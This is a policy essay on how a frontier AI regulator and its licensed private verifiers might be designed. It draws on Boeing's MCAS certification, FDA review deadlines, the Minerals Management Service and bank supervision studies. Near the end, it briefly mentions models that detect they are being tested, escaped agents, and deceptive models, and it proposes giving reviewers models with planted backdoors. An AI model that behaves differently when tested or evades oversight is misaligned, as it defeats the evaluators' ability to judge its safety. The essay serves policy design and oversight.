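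The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about these changes, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those staff. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

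The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a conflict of interest that expertise could not remove, because Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA had more than 1,000 people working on aircraft certification, far more than any AI regulator has, but it still understood the new software too poorly to notice what was missing from Boeing's account.

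Thomas's SRO would avoid part of this danger because its own full-time staff, rather than developers' employees, would run tests and audits. But he would also have "safety officers" inside the companies sign off on some evaluations, possibly under a license from the SRO. Their position would be much like that of Boeing's representatives. A license they could take to another employer would help, because a safety officer with other job prospects can more easily refuse to sign off. But with about five frontier developers, there would be few other jobs.

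In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, barred manufacturers from interfering with them, and required the agency to examine critical new features itself before delegating work on them. An AI law could copy all three rules. The last would be the most useful and the most expensive, because government staff would have to understand new capabilities before letting anyone else assess them.

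### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would use private experts without creating a single self-regulatory organization for the industry. Several licensed verification organizations could compete for work from the largest developers, and the Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules.

An applicant's plan would describe its testing methods, how it would keep them current, and its assessors' technical qualifications. The bill sets no minimum for those qualifications. The Under Secretary, possibly with advice from an expert panel, could grant a license only after finding that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

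The bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office would require a developer to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any serious limit on what it saw. This would be much better access than METR had when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
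| Verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment | Every six months |
| Developer tells the verifier how it will fix any problems | 14 days after receiving the report |
| Verifier gives an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate | 7 days after that |
| Developer sends the Under Secretary a summary and the verifier's opinion | 30 days after receiving the report |
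| Verifier reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds | 7 days after reaching that conclusion |
| Verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion |

Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a good safeguard, because the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. But the section on verifiers leaves the Under Secretary to decide by regulation when a developer must carry out the recommended fixes.

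Verifiers would also make value judgments, not only technical ones. They would decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A security specialist can estimate how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but technical expertise can't determine how much medical research would have to speed up to justify that risk. The bill leaves that decision to a private company unless the Under Secretary's rules settle it.

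A verifier could lose its license for reasons including a misleading plan, a loss of independence or outdated methods. It could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had failed to act. This rule gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

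A verifier would have a financial reason to please the developer it checks, because the developer would retain it and so would presumably choose and pay it. With five very large developers, a verifier that lost one client could lose a fifth of the possible market. The bill forbids developers to make an ordinary auditor's pay depend on the result, but it has no such ban for verifiers. The Under Secretary could add one to the conflict-of-interest rules, and could go further by assigning verifiers to developers.

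### Who would judge the verifiers

The scheme depends on the Under Secretary's ability to recognize a good verifier. Deciding that "every element" of a testing plan is adequate takes almost as much expertise as carrying out the tests. Yet the bill requires no technical qualifications for the Under Secretary and provides no general funding for the office. Officials who could not judge the methods would probably look at what they could judge, such as résumés, ownership and whether the paperwork was complete, as Boeing's certification documents for the MAX appeared to be.

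Courts could not make up for a weak office, because the bill makes licensed verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Only people who were seriously injured, or the representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier. Some immunity makes sense, because one disaster could bankrupt a small verifier and insurers might refuse to cover it. But a verifier that follows the Under Secretary's rules cannot, by definition, be guilty of willful misconduct, so even if the rules were poor, following them would protect it from both the regulator and the courts.

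The Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, would report to Congress each year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry. The bill does not require the office to examine whether the verifiers' assessments are correct, which independence alone does not ensure.

The Under Secretary does have one power that would help an office with few experts. The bill allows the office to order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, so it could have a second verifier repeat the first one's work. Suppose verifiers produce ten reports a year and three of them miss something serious. If the office picks n reports at random, and a repeat always reveals the mistake, the chance of finding at least one bad report is

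1 − C(7, n) / C(10, n)

where C(10, n) is the number of ways to choose n reports out of ten. Repeating two reports gives a 53% chance, and repeating four gives 83%. In practice the chance would be lower, because two verifiers that use the same methods may miss the same problems, and somebody would still have to decide which one was right when they disagreed.

Whoever checks private evaluators should work for the government and be able to test a model. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. Checking those evaluators is a good answer. The accounting board already does this for auditors of listed companies, selecting finished audits and looking for mistakes. CAISSI's staff could do the same for AI, with far fewer people than they would need to test every model themselves. Congress would have to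 give them access to the evaluators' files and require them to publish their findings, so that an official could not end the inspections simply by ordering them stopped.

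## What studies of other regulators show

No frontier AI regulator has operated long enough to be judged by its results. But researchers have studied older agencies, and some of their findings bear on choices in the AI bills, such as who should run the regulator and whether it should face deadlines. Most of these findings are correlations, and they apply imperfectly to frontier AI.

### Career managers and political appointees

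Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared US federal programs run by career officials with programs run by political appointees. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), the White House budget office's system under George W. Bush for grading programs from 0 to 100. Agencies and budget examiners together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program's purpose, planning, management and results. Results counted for half the score. Lewis matched 614 programs to the 245 people who ran the bureaus responsible for them.

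Programs under career managers averaged 69.6 points, compared with 63.5 under Senate-confirmed appointees and 58.7 under other political appointees. Appointees tend to run larger bureaus with more expensive programs, so Lewis adjusted for program type, budget and several other differences. The appointees' programs still scored 5 to 6 points lower, a modest gap that is roughly the distance between the 5th and 10th percentiles.

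Appointees had slightly more education and much more business experience than career managers, but neither was clearly associated with higher scores. Managers who had worked in the same bureau before taking charge scored 4 to 6 points higher, and each extra ten months in the job added about 2 points, although this benefit eventually faded. About 71% of career managers had worked in their bureau before, compared with 25% of Senate-confirmed appointees, and they had been in charge for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for the appointees. Based on Lewis's estimates, these two differences account for about 4 or 5 points, which is most of the gap between the two groups' scores.

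The lesson for an AI regulator is to promote people from inside and keep them. The Commerce Department's testing center, which lost two directors in 2026, did the opposite. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could be a career scientist from the center or a campaign aide. The Monkey Cage's *Presidential Patronage Makes for Bad Managers* (2013) summarizes a later study of 1,016 programs by Nick Gallo and Lewis, in which appointees from the campaign or party scored lower than both other appointees and career executives.

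Political experience did help with one task, giving a program a clear purpose and a sensible design. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 15 points higher on this measure. A new AI office might benefit from such experience in its first year, when it has to define its job.

Lewis also found that programs whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher, about twice the gap between appointees and career managers. But only 7% of the programs had such chiefs, so a few well-run bureaus could account for much of the result. Fixed terms have protected agency heads much less since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

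The scores are open to doubt. The White House was grading programs run by its own appointees, which should have favored the appointees and made the gap look smaller. Politics seems to have affected the grades in other ways too, since programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* cites several studies in which liberal agencies fared worse. When Lewis used the broad verbal grades, such as "adequate" and "effective", instead of the numbers, the appointee gap was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Only 6.8% of the programs were regulatory, so the study is mainly about how well people manage government programs, not how well they judge a dangerous product.

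### Approvals just before a deadline

Several AI proposals, including OpenAI's June 2026 plan, give reviewers a deadline. The best evidence on how deadlines affect technical judgment comes from the FDA's drug reviews.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and, in return, set targets for how quickly it reviewed their drugs. The agency had to review nine in ten priority drugs within six months and nine in ten others within 12 months, or risk losing fee money that paid its staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then bunched up just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. When Congress shortened the deadline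 for ordinary drugs to ten months in 1997, the surge in their approvals moved from the 12th month to the tenth, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

Whether the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more problems once patients were using them. The 2012 study repeated the analysis with 337 drugs over a longer period. The table gives the odds of each problem for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to drugs approved at other times.

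| Later problem | 2008 study, as first published | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 6.9 times |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Company discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

These are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference in risk when a problem is common. If 10% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 would mean that about 27% of the deadline drugs did, or 2.7 times the share. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change that ratio a lot.

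FDA officials objected in a 2008 letter that the data contained errors. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn accepted some corrections but defended their main conclusion. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the second study also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. In their own analysis, with cleaned data, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the 2008 letter, so the critics had a stake in the FDA's reputation, and Carpenter's team had a stake in its own finding.

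Other data lend the safety finding some support. Among 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. But products reviewed in under 200 days had about half the usual rate, perhaps because easy cases finish early, so a short review is not necessarily careless. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied informal deadlines such as the end of the month or year. In a summary of the work, they report that regulators across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.6% of approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected from an even spread. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had more serious side effects, including deaths.

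The calendar evidence is useful because a drug's safety should have little to do with whether its review ends near New Year, although regulators might leave difficult decisions until the end of the year. The evidence from FDA deadlines has the same problem. Reviewers with doubts about a drug may use all the time available, so drugs approved close to a deadline could have more safety problems even if the deadline didn't make the decisions worse.

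Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a deadline could do harm by leading reviewers to rush, since people notice immediately when an agency is late but may not discover a bad decision for years. Reviewers in a hurry may neglect the last stage of a drug review, which includes settling the warnings on the label. In an AI review, the equivalent would be deciding which safeguards a developer needs before release, which also comes last, after the tests.

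The evidence justifies being careful with deadlines but not abolishing them, since people can also die when a useful drug or defensive AI tool is delayed. OpenAI's plan has a flaw that the FDA system lacked, because it would let a developer release a model if the review was late, whereas a drug whose review was late stayed off the market. A law could let the center extend a review once, with written reasons, and avoid tying its budget to meeting deadlines. But developers release models so often that even a two-week extension would be a significant burden.

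### The offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while drilling a well for BP. Eleven people died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced he would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" among three new bodies.

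The same argument counts against putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Christopher Carrigan, who studied MMS in detail, thinks the argument is only partly right. His *Structured to Fail?* (2012) first uses the PART scores to test whether agencies with combined missions generally perform worse. He averaged only the part of each score that measured results, for 144 federal agencies.

| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
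|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does nothing else | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Combines regulation with another mission | 38 | 47.9 |

After Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leaning, the agencies with combined missions scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest. Their regulatory programs did no worse than their other programs, so the regulatory work does not explain their lower averages. In a government survey, 29% of employees at the combined-mission agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at the other two types of agency. Carrigan thinks confusion about goals explains part of the lower performance.

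Political bias in the scores was also large here. An agency as conservative as the Interior Department would be expected to score about 11 points higher than one as liberal as the Labor Department, a bigger difference than that between agencies with combined and single missions. Carrigan adjusted for this bias, but only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so their high average could easily be partly due to chance.

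Carrigan's history of MMS gives more reason to doubt that its structure caused the disaster. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), published in The Regulatory Review, explains that the agency had kept its missions well apart. Revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, while the regulators worked near the Gulf, mostly in Louisiana. The notorious misconduct, which included gifts from oil companies and sexual relationships with their employees, took place largely in the revenue unit. Congress also paid far more attention to revenue than to safety. Carrigan suspects that if either mission hindered the other, it was regulation that hindered revenue collection, because the two units had trouble sharing production data.

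Carrigan puts more weight on pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more energy. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) blames the industry for taking advantage of a weak regulator. These accounts are compatible because politicians who want more drilling have little reason to strengthen the agency that could stop it.

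In 2016, after the Minerals Management Service had been split up, the Government Accountability Office reported that the restructuring of the new safety bureau had not addressed long-standing deficiencies in its oversight. Moving AI oversight out of the Commerce Department could likewise leave the main pressure in place, because a president who wants American companies to win a race with China can press any federal agency.

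Separation can also cut a regulator off from information it needs. H.R. 9363 would limit how regulators use the testing center's information, which would write into law the kind of problem MMS had with its data. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* concludes that combined missions are usually most harmful when they conflict with a program's own targets. Testing models and writing rules about them mostly support each other, so it makes sense to keep the two functions close together, as long as someone protects the testers from political interference. Promoting a model's exports is much harder to reconcile with deciding whether to suspend it.

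### When supervisors leave

Carrigan found no clear relationship between an agency's total budget and its results. But that total includes grants and benefits that the agency passes on, so it is a poor measure of whether the agency has enough skilled staff. The evidence from banking is better, partly because one supervisory office lost much of its staff almost by accident.

In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisors quit instead of moving, and the number of examinations fell sharply. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche used this as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). The institutions that lost their supervisors grew faster, put more money into risky real estate and became more likely to fail than comparable institutions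 elsewhere. The office did not move because of the risks of individual lenders, so this study provides much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the PART studies do.

An AI regulator with a few dozen evaluators could lose its expertise just as quickly if a move, a pay cut or a political dispute drove away ten of them. A replacement at a savings and loan regulator could learn decades of accounting rules from a manual, but a new AI evaluator might have to reconstruct tests that only the previous team understood.

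Concentrating staff on a few large companies also appears to work. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, so a bank can receive more supervision than an equally large bank in another district because its neighbors are smaller. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used this difference in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) and found that the more closely supervised banks held less risky loans and had steadier results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging for frontier AI, where about five developers would get nearly all the attention.

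More inspections are not always useful, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Inspectors visited randomly chosen factories more than twice as often as others and found more violations, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra visits rarely uncovered the worst polluters, which the regulator was already good at finding through the visits it could direct itself. By analogy, a law requiring an equally thorough review of every minor model update might take evaluators away from the models that worry them most.

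Alexander Bolton, Rachel Augustine Potter and Sharece Thrower found in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (2016) that White House reviews of new regulations took longer when the reviewing office was short of staff. This suggests that the FRONTIER Act's unfunded office would probably either miss its six-month deadline for writing rules or write poor ones to meet it.

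The federal job cuts of 2025 will eventually produce more evidence. That spring, the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. Researchers will be able to see whether reviews slowed or became less reliable anyway, though they will have to account for how officials chose which offices to cut.

### Why most of the evidence is correlation

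That difficulty affects nearly all research on agency design, because governments don't assign structures at random. Presidents may send appointees to the programs that cause the most trouble, Congress tends to impose deadlines on agencies it considers slow, and ministers often reorganize regulators after a disaster.

Appointees' programs could score lower than career officials' because they are harder to run, even if both groups manage equally well. Suppose hard programs score 20 points lower than easy ones, and 60% of appointees' programs are hard but only 30% of career officials' are. Appointees' programs would then average 0.3 × 20 = 6 points lower, which is about the gap Lewis found. Lewis adjusted for the signs of difficulty he could measure, and a further statistical test gave no evidence that his estimates were misleading, but neither step can rule out differences in difficulty that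 nobody recorded.

The bias can also run in the other direction if governments break up the combined regulators that perform worst, because the ones that remain will look better than such agencies usually are. Carrigan points out that this would make his study understate the harm.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, much as developers probably would with verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted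 less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Still, it strengthens the case for assigning verifiers to developers and repeating some of their tests, and it suggests paying them from a common fund. An AI verifier's mistakes would be harder to catch than errors in measuring smoke from a chimney, because a second inspector may not agree with the first about whether a model is deceptive.

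### Too few companies and too few disasters

Frontier AI will be harder to study than any of these industries. The 2012 drug study compared 337 drugs. At the pace in the earlier staffing example, it would take almost ten years to collect as many frontier models, and the early models would have little in common with the late ones. Because there are so few companies, a single careless developer could also make a good regulator look bad.

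Catastrophes are, fortunately, much too rare to use as a measure. Suppose that one regulatory design leaves a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a better one reduces it to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of observations needed under each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, n is about 2,300 years under each design, so a regulator could halve the risk of catastrophe and no one could prove it from the record of disasters.

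Researchers would therefore need a more frequent event to count, but AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to pollution readings or drug withdrawals. Incident reports are a poor substitute, because a regulator that gets better at finding escaped agents will record more of them. Benchmark scores go out of date quickly, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

A government could measure how often reviewers find planted flaws by giving them test versions of models with hidden backdoors or weakened safeguards, as airport security agencies send undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons. If reviewers found 70% of the flaws under one arrangement and 50% under another, about 90 planted flaws under each would be enough to detect the difference, by the same formula. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than ones nobody knows about, and the test measures only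 detection, not independence or sound judgment about what to do next.

Legislators could also build small experiments into the rules from the start. An agency could randomly assign verifiers to developers, or it could pick routine reports at random for a second reading and publish how often the second reader finds something the first missed. This would cost little, and within a few years it would give Congress evidence from AI regulators themselves.
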